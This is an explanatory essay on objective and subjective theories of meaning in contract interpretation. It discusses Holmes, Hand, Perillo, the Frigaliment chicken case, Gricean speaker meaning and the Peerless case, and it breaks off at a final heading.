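# Objective and subjective theories of meaning in contract interpretation

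## Contract, intention and the rise of the objective theory

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. In the textbook account, one person makes an offer, a proposal on stated terms that shows readiness to honour them, and another person accepts it. Common law courts also require consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets. Offer and acceptance together make up mutual assent. The word "assent" suggests an event in the mind, and lawyers described it that way for part of the nineteenth century. Modern common law courts judge assent mainly by manifestations, the words and conduct by which one person shows an intention to another. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential but non-binding 1981 summary of United States law, includes this idea in its definition of assent. The section, quoted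 in *Contract as Agreement*, requires each party to make a promise or begin or render a performance.

What people intend usually matches what they say and do, but when it does not, a court needs a rule for choosing between them. Under a subjective theory, a contract means what the parties actually had in mind. Under an objective theory, it means what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person in some specified position. The choice affects both whether a contract exists, such as whether a remark was an offer or a nod was an acceptance, and what an admitted contract requires. A court could in principle apply one theory to the first question and the other theory to the second. But a large enough disagreement about meaning can reopen the question of whether a contract exists, because the parties may never have agreed to the same thing.

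### One exchange, six standards

Suppose Anna, a baker, emails Ben, who runs a café: "I'll bring you forty loaves biweekly for a year, £100 a delivery." Ben replies, "Agreed." Anna means one delivery every two weeks, or 26 in the year, but Ben thinks she means two a week, or 104. Some days earlier, Ben had told Anna that he throws bread away after three days. Ben doesn't know that Anna rents a kitchen only on alternate Mondays.

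Anna owes 26 deliveries if the speaker's intention governs, and 104 if the hearer's actual understanding does. Perillo (2000), in *The Origins of the Objective Theory of Contract Formation and Interpretation*, calls both standards purely subjective, differing only in whose mind counts, and doubts that any developed economy would fully adopt either. Each binds one party to the other's private meanings, and it is very hard to catch a witness who lies about his own past thoughts. Ben was also a speaker when he wrote "Agreed", so a rule that favours the speaker favours Anna or Ben depending on which email the judge is interpreting.

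A court might instead enforce only a meaning that both parties shared. Anna and Ben shared none, so they did not agree on the number of deliveries and may well have no contract. If both had meant twice a week, the court would enforce that meaning. It would also enforce "every third day" if they habitually used "biweekly" that way, even though nobody else does. Lawyers usually class this standard as subjective. Perillo is not sure they should, because a secret code that two people have agreed on is hardly a fact about one person's mind.

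The reasonable recipient is an imagined reader in Ben's position who knows what Ben knew. That reader has heard about the three-day rule, sees that a fortnightly delivery would leave the café without usable bread most of the time, and takes Anna to be offering two deliveries a week. Ben wins because the earlier conversation supports this reading, not because he sincerely believed it. The kitchen is irrelevant because he had no way of knowing about it.

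A detached observer has only the two emails and a dictionary, which gives both senses of "biweekly". The observer may be unable to choose between them, or may pick the more common one. Perillo warns that a standard this remote from the parties can yield a meaning that neither intended.

The last test uses the "normal speaker of English", a figure the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. introduced in 1899. A court asks what the words would mean if an ordinary speaker used them in Anna's circumstances. The test takes the perspective of a speaker, but an imaginary one. Its result depends on which circumstances count. If they include having a kitchen only on alternate Mondays, an ordinary speaker would mean every two weeks. If only the facts visible to both sides count, the answer is twice a week, and the test hardly differs from the reasonable recipient test.

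The first *Restatement of Contracts* (1932) gives another list of six standpoints, including the usage of a trade or locality and the meaning the speaker would expect the hearer to take.

### The will theory

The demand for a shared meaning was based on the will theory, which holds that a person owes a contractual duty because he has willed it, and that a contract exists where two wills coincide. Perillo names among its proponents Hugo Grotius, Immanuel Kant and the French jurist Robert Joseph Pothier, whose treatise on sale dates from 1762. Pothier imagined an owner who means to sell a house for 9,000 livres to someone who believes he is taking a nine-year lease at that price. There is no consent, so there is neither a sale nor a lease.

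English writers adopted the theory partly because they had none of their own. *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* (O'Gorman, 2021) explains that the older law had separate procedures for promises under seal, for debts, and for promises the other side had relied on to its detriment. No single idea explained why promises were binding. As those procedures declined, jurists wanted a principle, and they borrowed one from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the German interpreter of Roman law, who made an agreement of wills an element of contract. Frederick Pollock's treatise of 1876 and William Anson's of 1879 both drew on his work. Meanwhile, judges spoke of a "meeting of the minds", or *consensus ad idem*, Latin for agreement on the same thing.

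Taken literally, the phrase is hard to apply to contracts made by post. If both wills must coincide at one moment, a seller who changes his mind while the buyer's acceptance is in the post has made no contract. Perillo reports that a French appeal court held roughly that in 1870. The English judges in *Adams v. Lindsell* (1818) had upheld a contract on similar facts by treating the sellers as if they repeated their offer at every instant while their letter was on its way. This continuing assent was a fiction, since the sellers had in fact changed their minds.

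### Holmes's argument

Holmes made his case against the will theory in *The Common Law* (1881), which argued that legal liability tends to move away from inner blame and towards external standards. *Objective Interpretation and Objective Meaning in Holmes and Dickerson* (Kelley, 2001) shows how Holmes applied this thesis to contract. He reduced a contract to a promise and consideration. A promise was an accepted assurance that some event would happen, and the law would conclusively presume acceptance once the other side gave the consideration. Consideration was whatever the terms of the deal presented as the inducement for the promise, so private motive was irrelevant. In an example that O'Gorman repeats, a painter who promises a picture may care chiefly about fame, but a promised fee still supports the bargain.

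Holmes therefore concluded that overt acts, not states of mind, make a contract. His deeper reason was his belief that legal duties rested on public policy, by which he meant the consequences of a rule for society. Having a duty to keep a contract meant facing the prospect of paying damages for breaking it. On that view the promisor's will has no special importance, and a Kantian argument about its freedom is irrelevant. Holmes had used the phrase "meeting of the minds" comfortably in 1871, but by 1896 he was complaining in a letter that "there never was a more unfortunate expression used".

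The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah objected that the overt acts in a contract are mostly statements, and that on Holmes's own account of a promise, these statements convey that someone intends to assure someone else of something. Holmes's theory therefore still relies on an inner state, one step removed, and accepts outward evidence of it. Kelley takes the objection seriously but does not think it shows Holmes to be inconsistent. He thinks that in 1881 Holmes lacked an account of how words get their meaning that did not require a search for the speaker's intention.

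The missing account first appears in Holmes's dissent in *Nash v. Minnesota Title Insurance & Trust Co.* (1895). A title company had assured a lender that the title to a property was perfect, though it knew of an earlier $30,000 mortgage. Its officers wanted to testify that they had used the word "perfect" in some technical sense. Most of the Massachusetts court thought they should be allowed to, but Holmes disagreed. He reasoned that a person who makes a business statement to get others to part with money knows that they will take his words in the usual sense, and must find out at his own risk what that sense is.

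Holmes (1899) turned this into a general argument in *The Theory of Legal Interpretation*, answering F. Vaughan Hawkins, who had written that all interpretation aims to discover the ideas in the writer's mind.

1. People expect a legal document to have one meaning, but words have several, even in the dictionary. A reader has to choose.
2. The reader chooses first by looking at the sentence and then at the rest of the document. At this stage the guide is general usage, and the writer's quirks play no part.
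3. Some looseness remains when the reader tries to match the words to actual things, so the court hears evidence of the circumstances. It does so to learn "what those words would mean in the mouth of a normal speaker of English", and what this particular man meant is a different question. The normal speaker is a relative of the prudent man, the imaginary careful person against whom courts measure negligence.
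4. In a contract the words express the wishes of two people, who are adversaries. If each meant something different, a lawmaker can hold both to the judge's reading or can let the contract fail.
5. Letting it fail would make contracts much harder to enforce against whoever stands to lose by them. It would also be unjust, because each party has notice that the other will understand him as a normal speaker would be understood, and neither can complain when the court does the same.

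Holmes foresaw an objection to the third step. If a donor leaves "Blackacre" to "John Smith", but owned two Blackacres and the directory lists two John Smiths, courts hear direct evidence of which he intended. Holmes replied that a proper name in theory belongs to only one person or thing, so two identical names are really two different words, and the evidence of intention shows which word the donor used. He likewise argued that in a case about two ships called *Peerless*, the parties had said different things. On this view, courts would not hear such evidence about a gift of "my gold watch" from a man with several, because "watch" is a common noun.

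The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which also helps address the doubt about Anna's kitchen. Ben has notice that people will read "biweekly" in light of what he and Anna both know, but he has no notice of her rental arrangements. Holmes wrote of a testator's words "under his circumstances" but of a contract "under the circumstances", and his appeal to fairness works only if both sides could see the circumstances of the contract.

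His fourth step is less secure, because a court has another option: it can enforce the meaning of whichever party was less to blame for the confusion. Holmes had accepted a version of this in 1881, when he allowed that a man who knows what the other side takes a word to mean may be held to that meaning. By 1899 he was stricter, even about meanings the parties shared. He supposed that parties who agreed aloud that "five hundred feet" in their document should mean one hundred inches could not prove it for purposes of interpretation, though he allowed evidence of local or class usage. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from notice, because two people who have agreed on a code know how each will understand the other, and holding them to a normal speaker's meaning protects neither.

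### Hand and the twenty bishops

Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, gave the objective theory its most famous image in a 1911 case about a failed stockbroking firm. According to the record in *Ernst v. Mechanics' & Metals Nat. Bank of City of New York*, New York brokers had to deliver and pay for stock the day after a trade, and they needed bank credit to do it. Banks provided this credit through one-day "clearance loans". On 19 January 1910 National City Bank lent Lathrop, Haskins & Co. $500,000 in this way, and the firm failed that same day. The bank had meanwhile obtained securities from the firm. Hotchkiss, the trustee collecting the bankrupt firm's property for its creditors, sued to recover them as a preference, a transfer that lets one creditor of a failing debtor get ahead of the rest.

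The dispute turned on whether the bank had a right to the securities before the firm handed them over. If the understanding behind the loan had given it such a right, the handover merely honoured it. If the loan was unsecured, the handover put the bank ahead of the firm's other creditors. What the bank and the brokers thought they were doing therefore had some bearing on the case, but Hand gave private beliefs no weight. In *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank of New York* (1911) he described a contract as a duty that attaches "by the mere force of law" to certain acts of the parties, most often speaking or writing. Even if "twenty bishops" proved that a party had meant something other than the usual meaning of his words, the court would hold him to the usual meaning unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar. Hand added that the parties' other words or acts could establish a peculiar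 meaning, which would then prevail.

The trustee won before Hand and again on appeal. Holmes, by then on the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote its opinion in *National City Bank v. Hotchkiss* (1913). A companion decision, *Mechanics' & Metals National Bank v. Ernst* (1913), followed it as authority that handing over securities for a clearance loan was an illegal preference. Holmes's tone is milder than Hand's. According to the Court's official summary, courts may go far to carry out what a bank and its customer mutually understood, but an intent will fail if it is doubtful or inconsistent with the legal effect of the dominant facts.

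So the bishops passage went well beyond the facts of *Hotchkiss*. The dispute was between one lender and a trustee for other creditors, who were strangers to the loan and had good reason to object to rights based on an understanding they could not see. No promisor was pleading a secret meaning against the person he had promised. Nevertheless, according to *Contract as Agreement*, lawyers and scholars were still citing the passage almost a century later.

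It also shaped Hand's reputation, perhaps unfairly. O'Gorman (2019), in *Learned Hand and the Objective Theory of Contract Interpretation*, observes that scholars call Hand a "pure objectivist" based on three opinions. The label fits badly with the rest of his record, since he criticised formalism and interpreted statutes by looking for the legislature's intention. O'Gorman accepts that Hand was zealous about the objective theory but finds his approach to contracts more modern than the label suggests. Even the bishops passage supports this view, since it allows for mutual mistake and for meanings that the parties' other conduct reveals.

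### Perillo's revision

Earlier historians, including Lawrence Friedman, Morton Horwitz and Grant Gilmore, held that contract law was subjective in the early nineteenth century and became objective as markets grew and merchants wanted predictability. Gilmore credited Holmes with inventing the new theory. Perillo rejects all of this, arguing that objective approaches had dominated the common law for as long as there are records, and that the will theory had a brief influence that changed how judges talked more than how they decided.

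His early evidence includes *Doctor and Student*, a sixteenth-century dialogue in which the student of common law maintains that human law cannot judge "the intent inward in the heart". A man who promises twenty pounds to whoever marries his daughter owes the money even if he never thought himself bound. In one medieval case an abbot granted a man land in return for a deed giving up certain rights over the abbey's common. The court held the deed void because it did not state in whose favour the man gave up the rights, though everyone could see that he meant the abbot. At one time a thief who sealed a document with a stolen signet ring bound the ring's owner.

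Perillo compares what nineteenth-century writers said about intention with what courts did. James Kent, the New York judge and author, wrote that the parties' plain intent would control even the literal terms of their contract. Yet when a promissory note for $80 with no payment date came before him, he refused to hear evidence of the date the parties had agreed on. More generally, from the late 1500s the parties to a lawsuit could not testify in it, so even a judge who believed in the meeting of minds had to infer intention from documents, disinterested witnesses and circumstances.

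Legislatures removed the bar between 1843 and 1851 in England and from 1846 onwards in the American states. At first courts let parties testify to what they had intended, but they then grew alarmed at the perjury this invited. In *Dillon v. Anderson* (1870), New York's highest court approved a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant answer whether he had "intended" to make an individual contract. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), an English dispute over a buyer who wanted old oats and received new ones, Judge Blackburn said that a man who behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing is as bound as if he had meant to agree, provided the other side contracts in that belief. Holmes first cited *Smith v. Hughes* on this point in 1881. His 1873 edition of Kent's *Commentaries* had cited it only on misrepresentation. In Perillo's account, Holmes hurried to the head of a movement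 that was already under way.

Perillo's argument about which came first is convincing because the dates settle it. His argument about causes is weaker. He infers from the sequence of events that the new testimony rules made the courts return to relying on outward signs. This is a good inference, given how often judges of the period worried about perjury. But he can't rule out a link between the change and commerce just because he found no evidence of one. The courts also did not change their approach all at once. In *Dickinson v. Dodds* (1876), five years after *Smith v. Hughes*, an English appeal judge still required "the same mind" in both parties.

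"Return" is also a slightly misleading word for what happened in the 1870s, because the earlier objectivity was of a different kind. The court that voided the abbot's deed knew what the man meant but would not give effect to it, because it treated meaning as a property of the words. Blackburn's reasonable person, by contrast, tries to work out what someone means. Perillo himself traces this change and gives much of the credit to William Paley, an English clergyman. Paley argued in 1785 that a promisor must keep an ambiguous promise in the sense he knew the other side took it. His example was Tamerlane, who promised the garrison of Sebastia that he would shed no blood if they surrendered, and then buried them alive. Paley's rule depends on what the promisor believed about his hearer, so the modern objective theory developed in part from a partly subjective rule.

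### Frank's attack

Jerome Frank, who sat with Hand on the federal appeals court in New York, thought the objective theory had gone too far. He explained why in a concurring opinion in *Ricketts v. Pennsylvania R.R.* (1946), where a railroad employee had signed a release of his claim for an injury. Frank did not want to revive the will theory, and he accepted that courts attach many consequences to a contract that neither party ever thought about. But he argued that the objectivists had made the opposite mistake by treating every kind of contract alike and trying to exclude actual intention at every stage. He thought they had borrowed the "reasonable man" from the law of accidents partly out of a taste for symmetry. He also doubted that the standard was very objective, since jurors apply it and bring their own reactions to it.

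That last doubt calls into question one of Holmes's own hopes. Holmes disliked leaving people's rights to the "accidental feelings of a jury", as O'Gorman recounts, and wanted judges to settle more questions themselves. An external standard helps with this only if different people applying it reach the same answer.

Perillo's history supports Frank's complaint about excluding intention everywhere, since it shows that courts never did so. When someone tries to escape a contract because of threats or lies, judges commonly ask whether that particular person gave in or was deceived. Samuel Williston, the American treatise writer most closely identified with the objective theory, endorsed that approach to duress in 1920. Holmes had also proposed external tests for fraud and mistake, but the courts ignored him.

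Cohen's argument in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* that contract law contains four objective theories also supports the charge of false uniformity. One theory treats outward signs as evidence of what a party intended. Under another, which predominates in the rules on offer and acceptance, the test is what the promisor manifested to the promisee, as the promisee reasonably understood it. A third determines intention from the written text, and a fourth from what an average party would have meant. A judge who says that the objective theory applies must therefore still decide which of the four to use.

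## The chicken contract: what words mean and what speakers mean

In the spring of 1957, a Swiss company bought frozen chicken from a New York sales company, but the two companies meant different kinds of bird by "chicken." Judge Friendly (1960), who tried the resulting lawsuit, *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, stated the issue as "what is chicken?"

Two contracts, both dated 2 May, covered "US Fresh Frozen Chicken, Grade A, Government Inspected, Eviscerated". The first was for 75,000 pounds of birds weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at $33 per hundred pounds, and 25,000 pounds of birds weighing 1½ to 2 pounds, at $36.50. The second was for 50,000 pounds of the heavier birds at the same price and 25,000 pounds of the lighter ones at $37. When the first shipment reached Switzerland, the buyer found that the heavier birds were stewing chickens, which are older and tougher.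 The buyer protested, but the seller shipped the second order the next day, again with stewing chickens as the heavier birds, then halted those birds at Rotterdam.

The buyer sued for breach of the seller's warranty that the goods would match their description. It argued that "chicken" meant a young bird, suitable for broiling or frying. The seller argued that the word meant any bird of the species that met the contract's weight and quality requirements.

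### The evidence

Dictionaries supported both readings, so Friendly looked next at the rest of the contract. The buyer pointed out that birds of 1½ to 2 pounds are always young, and inferred that the heavier ones had to be young too. Friendly was not persuaded, reasoning that a contract for apples in two sizes could be filled with different kinds of apple even if only one kind came in both sizes.

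The buyer next argued that its cables, though mostly in German, used the English word "chicken" because it was narrower than the German *Huhn*, which covers both *Brathuhn* (broilers) and *Suppenhuhn* (stewing chickens). It claimed that the seller's officers, who knew German well, should have noticed. But the buyer had opened the negotiations through a man named Stovicek. The seller's secretary, Bauer, testified that he had asked Stovicek what kind of chickens the buyer wanted and was told "any kind of chickens". Bauer then asked, in German, whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and Stovicek said yes. Friendly believed Bauer and held that the buyer could not rely on its cable to define "chicken" in the contract while rejecting the explanation given by the man it had trusted with the cable.

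Trade usage might have supported the buyer's reading, but the seller was new to the poultry business, so the buyer had to prove either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that it was so notorious and universal that a court could presume knowledge. Three witnesses testified that "chicken" meant a young bird, but two of them had not relied on that meaning in their own dealings. One, a buyer for Swiss cooperatives, wrote "broiler" when he wanted a broiler. The other worked for a company that had supplied the disputed birds, and when the seller inquired about "chickens," he asked whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens. A witness for the seller, who ran a processing plant, testified that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." Published price lists and statistics offered support for both readings.

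Department of Agriculture regulations also helped the seller. They listed six classes of chicken, including "Hen or stewing chicken or fowl", and the contract called for government grading and inspection. The buyer answered that the contract incorporated the regulations' grades but not their definitions, but Friendly found merit in the seller's view that the parties had adopted the definitions as well.

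The other was price. The contract price for the heavier birds was 33 cents a pound, but broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents in late April. Across both contracts, a seller supplying broilers would have lost between $2,500 and $5,000 on the heavier birds. The seller paid 30 cents a pound for stewing chickens, which left a margin of $3,750 before other expenses. The buyer observed that 33 is closer to 35 than to 30. This was a weak answer because, as Friendly noted, the buyer could not have expected the seller to take a loss on purpose.

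### Why the burden of proof mattered

Friendly found that the seller had believed stewing chickens would satisfy the contract. That belief mattered only because it coincided with a meaning available to others, which a dictionary, the regulations, some trade usage, the market and Stovicek's answer all supported. Friendly did not decide what the buyer had meant. As plaintiff, the buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it had not done so.

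The court therefore never held that "chicken" means any chicken. If the buyer had refused the birds and the seller had sued for the price, the seller would presumably have had to show that stewing chickens fitted the description. If the evidence were evenly balanced, whichever side sued would lose. Here it probably was not, since Stovicek's answer and the price both favoured the seller, but Friendly did not need to decide how strongly the evidence favoured the seller.

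Judge Friendly thought the case illustrated Holmes's remark that a contract depends on two people having said the same thing, whether or not they meant the same thing. The remark doesn't settle the dispute, because both companies said "chicken" and the court still had to decide what the word committed them to. Much of the evidence it used, such as the cables, Stovicek's answer and the price, concerned what someone in the seller's place could take the buyer to mean.

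### Speaker meaning

The British philosopher Paul Grice offered an influential account of what it is for a person to mean something in *Meaning* (1957). He set aside natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, because nobody has to intend it. In a version he gave in 1969, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends three things:

1. that her hearer respond in a certain way, for instance by forming a belief;
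2. that the hearer recognise that she intends this; and
3. that the hearer respond at least partly because he recognises it.

The second condition excludes hidden manipulation. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man but not to see that anyone intended this, so he means nothing by the handkerchief. The third condition excludes cases in which the evidence alone is enough to convince the audience. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to learn that John is dead, but she would learn it from the head whatever he intended.

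On this account, speaker meaning requires more than a wish. The Swiss company meant broilers by "chicken" only if it intended the seller to gather from its words that it wanted them. Merely wanting broilers and hoping the order would bring them was not enough. The company claimed such an intention in its argument about *Huhn*, when it said it had picked a word whose significance a German speaker ought to notice. A speaker with such an intention may still have meant something even if nobody understood it.

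Grice explained how hearers work out what speakers mean in his 1967 lectures at Harvard, part of which appeared as *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation presume each other to be cooperating, and he set out what cooperation requires in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell. The passer-by has not said so, but her remark would be pointless otherwise, and she can see that he will reason this way and does nothing to stop him.

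The seller could reason similarly about the cable. The word "chicken" covers two kinds of bird. A buyer who wants an acceptance will offer a price that somebody could accept, and 33 cents is a plausible offer for stewing chickens but not for broilers. The seller would also expect a buyer who insisted on young birds to say so, since adding the word "broiler" would have been easy. The seller may therefore conclude that the buyer will take any chicken. Grice used the maxims mainly to explain what speakers imply beyond what they say, and treated the choice between two senses of a word as part of working out what they said, but the same kind of reasoning applies to both.

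The buyer's argument about *Huhn* has this structure too. An English word stands out in a German cable, and a reader who presumes that the writer had a reason for using it may infer a special meaning. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel such an inference by adding something inconsistent with it. Stovicek's "any kind of chickens" canceled the inference, provided he had authority to explain the cable.

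The maxims are harder to apply to a negotiation, because buyers and sellers cooperate only up to a point. A trader may keep quiet to gain an advantage, so the inference from silence is less safe than it would be between friends. The inference from price is safer, since even a hard bargainer wants the other side to know what he is offering to buy. But it depends on the buyer knowing the market, and Friendly was not sure that the buyer did. If the buyer did not, the seller may have reasoned well and still misunderstood the buyer.

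### Humpty Dumpty and Mrs Malaprop

Conventional meaning is what words mean under the shared rules of a language or trade. The rules of English did not settle this case, because they allow both the broad and the narrow sense of "chicken." E. Allan Farnsworth's article *"Meaning" in the Law of Contracts* (1967) distinguishes two ways in which such rules can leave a word's meaning unsettled. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and ambiguous if it has separate senses. "Young" is vague, since no exact age separates young hens from old ones. "Chicken" was ambiguous, because a stewing hen is clearly a chicken in the broad sense and clearly not one in the narrow sense. More precise wording about age would not have helped a drafter who had not noticed the two senses.

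Even if conventions don't settle what a word means, it doesn't follow that the speaker's choice does. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Humpty Dumpty claims that a word means "just what I choose it to mean". When he says "There's glory for you!", Alice tells him she doesn't know what he means. He replies that of course she doesn't, until he tells her, and explains that by "glory" he meant a nice knock-down argument.

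On Grice's account, that reply defeats Humpty Dumpty's claim. He did not expect Alice to recognise what he was trying to convey, so he can hardly have intended her to. The philosopher Keith Donnellan, accused of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory, answered that people cannot intend to achieve something by means they believe to be hopeless. He added that if he ended his own reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him because they knew the story. The same words can therefore carry the unusual meaning once the hearer knows it.

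Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, discussed this exchange in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986). The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says those words when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. The audience understands her, although no convention of English gives "derangement" that sense. Davidson explained this with two "theories", or ways of assigning meanings to a speaker's words. The hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker. When she says something odd, he adjusts it to form a passing theory, which is how he does interpret her on that occasion. Communication succeeds when the hearer's passing theory matches the one she intended him to use. Davidson concluded that shared conventions, learned in advance, are neither enough for communication nor strictly necessary to it.

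Michael Dummett, a British philosopher, replied that the shared language comes first. The hearer can correct Mrs Malaprop's sentence because he knows the words she was aiming at, and speakers ordinarily accept being held to the common meaning of their words. In a contract dispute, Davidson's view explains why a court should enforce the intended meaning of a slip if the other side understood it. Dummett's view gives a reason to hold the speaker to ordinary usage if the other side did not understand the intended meaning and had no sign of a mistake.

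### Two theories of contract, several kinds of meaning

The subjective theory does not match speaker meaning well, and the objective theory does not match conventional meaning well. A party who testifies about what he had in mind may be describing a wish that he never tried to communicate, and a rule that enforced it would go beyond anything he meant. A subjective theory limited to speaker meaning would be more defensible, but it would still bind the hearer whenever the speaker sincerely but unreasonably expected to be understood. It would also leave out what the hearer actually understood, which Klass (2018), in *Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law*, also counts as subjective meaning.

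The objective theory is just as mixed. Klass distinguishes plain meaning from use meaning. Plain meaning is what an experienced reader can get from a document with a dictionary, a knowledge of English and a general understanding of the social world. Use meaning is how a reasonable person would understand the words in the circumstances. In one of his examples, a contract to repair a steam turbine protected the owner against "all" loss from injury to property. Its plain meaning covers damage to the owner's own property, but the parties' past dealings might show that they meant only damage to other people's. California's highest court held that the repairer could present evidence of this. New York's courts would exclude it if the document was complete and unambiguous. Plain meaning and use meaning are both objective, so the two states' disagreement is within the objective theory.

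Use meaning can differ greatly from dictionary meaning. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.*, a 1907 Missouri case, an employee threatened to leave unless he got a new contract, and the company's president answered, "Go ahead, you're all right". Those words don't conventionally mean that a contract is renewed, but as a relevant answer to the employee's demand, they conveyed a yes. The appeal court held that there was a contract if a reasonable man would have understood them that way and the employee did, whatever the president privately intended.

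James Edelman, a judge of Australia's highest court, accordingly treats the objective standard as a version of ordinary understanding. People in conversation try to grasp what the speaker intended, and Edelman (2020) argues in *The Interpretation of Written Contracts* that the core principles for written contracts should not be essentially different. "The intention of the parties" is shorthand for what a reasonable person would understand a notional reasonable author, in the position of both parties, to have intended. The reasonable recipient is thus usually trying to recover speaker meaning, but the result stands even if the actual speaker meant something else. Holmes's normal-speaker test, by contrast, started from general usage.

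The older practice was closer to conventional meaning. Edelman compares it to John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching symbols, without understanding a word. The man translates but does not interpret, since he never asks what the writer intended. English conveyancers, the lawyers who drafted transfers of land, likewise relied on words whose meanings the law had fixed, so that nobody's title would depend on context. This helped later owners, who could not have known what the original parties had discussed. That reason for ignoring context is weaker for Stovicek's conversation with Bauer, since the dispute was between the two companies he had brought together.

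Grice's account also needs adjustment before it applies to contracts. It assumes one speaker and an audience, but in the chicken case, as with Anna and Ben, both sides were speakers. The buyer first used "chicken" in its cable, the seller used it again in the document confirming the sale, and the warranty was the seller's promise. Klass reports that most American courts now follow a mixed rule. In his admittedly simplified version, a meaning that both parties held governs, and the objective meaning governs when their understandings differ.

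Klass also counts the purpose of a term among the kinds of meaning that courts use. A court works out that purpose much as one might work out what a tool is for. In a 1927 New York case, a coal contract treated any tonnage still unshipped at its expiry as cancelled. The buyer had refused some shipments, and relied on this clause to avoid liability for coal that the seller then held back. The court read the clause as covering only coal that the seller had left unshipped by using its option to reduce deliveries, although the literal words were broader. For some questions, courts look instead to apparent beliefs and intentions, as when they infer an agreement from conduct and have no words to interpret. Klass calls finding any of these meanings "interpretation", and calls the rule that gives one of them legal effect "construction".

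### Friendly's second thoughts

Within months, an appeal about surplus nets led Friendly to wonder whether he had decided the chicken case on the right ground. The United States Army had advertised the nets as Manila rope. A dealer won them with a bid of $30,893 without inspecting them, and some turned out to be made of other, cheaper rope. Medina (1961), writing for the majority, refused to release the dealer from the contract because the terms disclaimed any warranty of description and urged bidders to inspect.

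Friendly dissented. He wrote that the government had intended to sell those lots whether or not they were Manila, while the dealer had intended to buy only if they were. He asked, as "a question rather than a conclusion", whether their minds had failed to meet, as in the English case about two ships called *Peerless*. In a footnote he suggested that *Frigaliment* "might better have been placed on that ground". The buyer in that case would still bear the loss because of the seller's "not unjustifiable" change of position.

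On that view the companies had made no contract for the heavier birds, so there was no warranty for the seller to break. The buyer might then have asked to undo the transaction, but by that time the seller had bought and shipped the birds. The new ground would reach the same result but is harder to support. It requires a finding that the buyer really did mean broilers, which the original judgment avoided. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence about Stovicek and the price. If that evidence would have led a reasonable seller to think that any chicken would do, then under the objective theory there was a contract on the seller's terms, even though the two companies meant different things.

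## The two ships called Peerless: when each side meant something different

The English case that Friendly had in mind, *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), arose from a sale of Indian cotton during the American Civil War. Raffles had agreed to sell the defendants 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". The price was 17¼ old pence a pound, according to the declaration setting out his claim in the Court of Exchequer. Two ships called *Peerless* left Bombay for England in 1863, one in October and the other in December. Raffles offered the buyers cotton from the December ship, and they refused to take it or pay for it.

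The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson wrote a history of the case, *Contracts for Cotton to Arrive* (1989). Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson cite a later version of it in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008) and report that the price of cotton fell between the two ships' arrivals. By the time the second ship docked, the buyers had good reason to want to escape the contract, whatever they had meant when they made it.

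When Raffles sued, the buyers answered that they had meant the October ship and that he had never offered them cotton from it. Raffles demurred, meaning he argued that this answer failed in law even if its facts were true. So no jury heard evidence about what anyone had meant, and the judges assumed that the buyers' account of their own intention was true.

Raffles's lawyer, Milward, argued that any ship called *Peerless* would do, because the name mattered only if the ship sank, which would end the contract. Chief Baron Pollock, the presiding judge, replied that this was like letting a seller fulfil a contract for goods in warehouse A with similar goods from warehouse B. He also compared the case to a sale of wine from a particular estate when two estates share the name. Milward then objected that the buyers were using outside evidence to contradict a written contract. He said that they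 did not allege fraud, and that intention was "of no avail, unless stated at the time of the contract".

Mellish, for the buyers, conceded that nothing in the contract pointed to a particular ship. But he argued that once it appeared that two ships of that name were about to sail, there was a latent ambiguity, one that emerges only when the words are applied to the facts. Evidence could then be given, he said, to show that each side had meant a different ship, in which case there was no *consensus ad idem* and therefore no contract. The judges stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers without giving reasons.

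### Three explanations of the result

Mellish's explanation became the usual one. Solan and colleagues, for instance, say the court accepted that no contract existed because the parties did not have the same transaction in mind. But some of the judges' remarks during argument fit a different explanation. Baron Martin complained that Raffles was imposing on the buyers "a contract different from that which he entered into", and Pollock said they had bought only the cotton on a particular ship. Taken literally, these remarks mean there was a contract for October cotton.

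The buyers would win whether there was no contract or a contract for October cotton, since Raffles had not offered them October cotton. The court did not decide between the two, but the difference would have mattered if prices had risen and the buyers had sued Raffles for failing to deliver from the October ship. They would have won only if there was a contract for October cotton.

Holmes gave the third explanation, that the parties had said different things because "Peerless" was really two names. He wrote in *The Theory of Legal Interpretation* that the "mere difference of intent as such is immaterial".

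Holmes's explanation preserves the objective theory, but because the two names look and sound alike, they can be told apart only by asking what each speaker had in mind, which is the inquiry he wanted to keep out of contract law. It also makes too much depend on whether a word is a proper name or a common noun. If the contract had said "by the mail steamer" and two mail steamers had sailed, the buyers would have had no defence on Holmes's view, because "steamer" is a common noun, although the confusion would have been the same. And if the parties said different things, there should be no contract even where Raffles knew which ship the buyers meant and kept quiet.

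The reasonable recipient test can explain the result without treating "Peerless" as two words that sound alike. Suppose the buyers had heard only of the October ship and Raffles only of the December one. A reasonable person in either side's position would take "Peerless" to mean the ship that side had heard of. Because each side was both speaker and hearer, the test gives two answers, and a court has no reason to prefer either.

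### The modern rule

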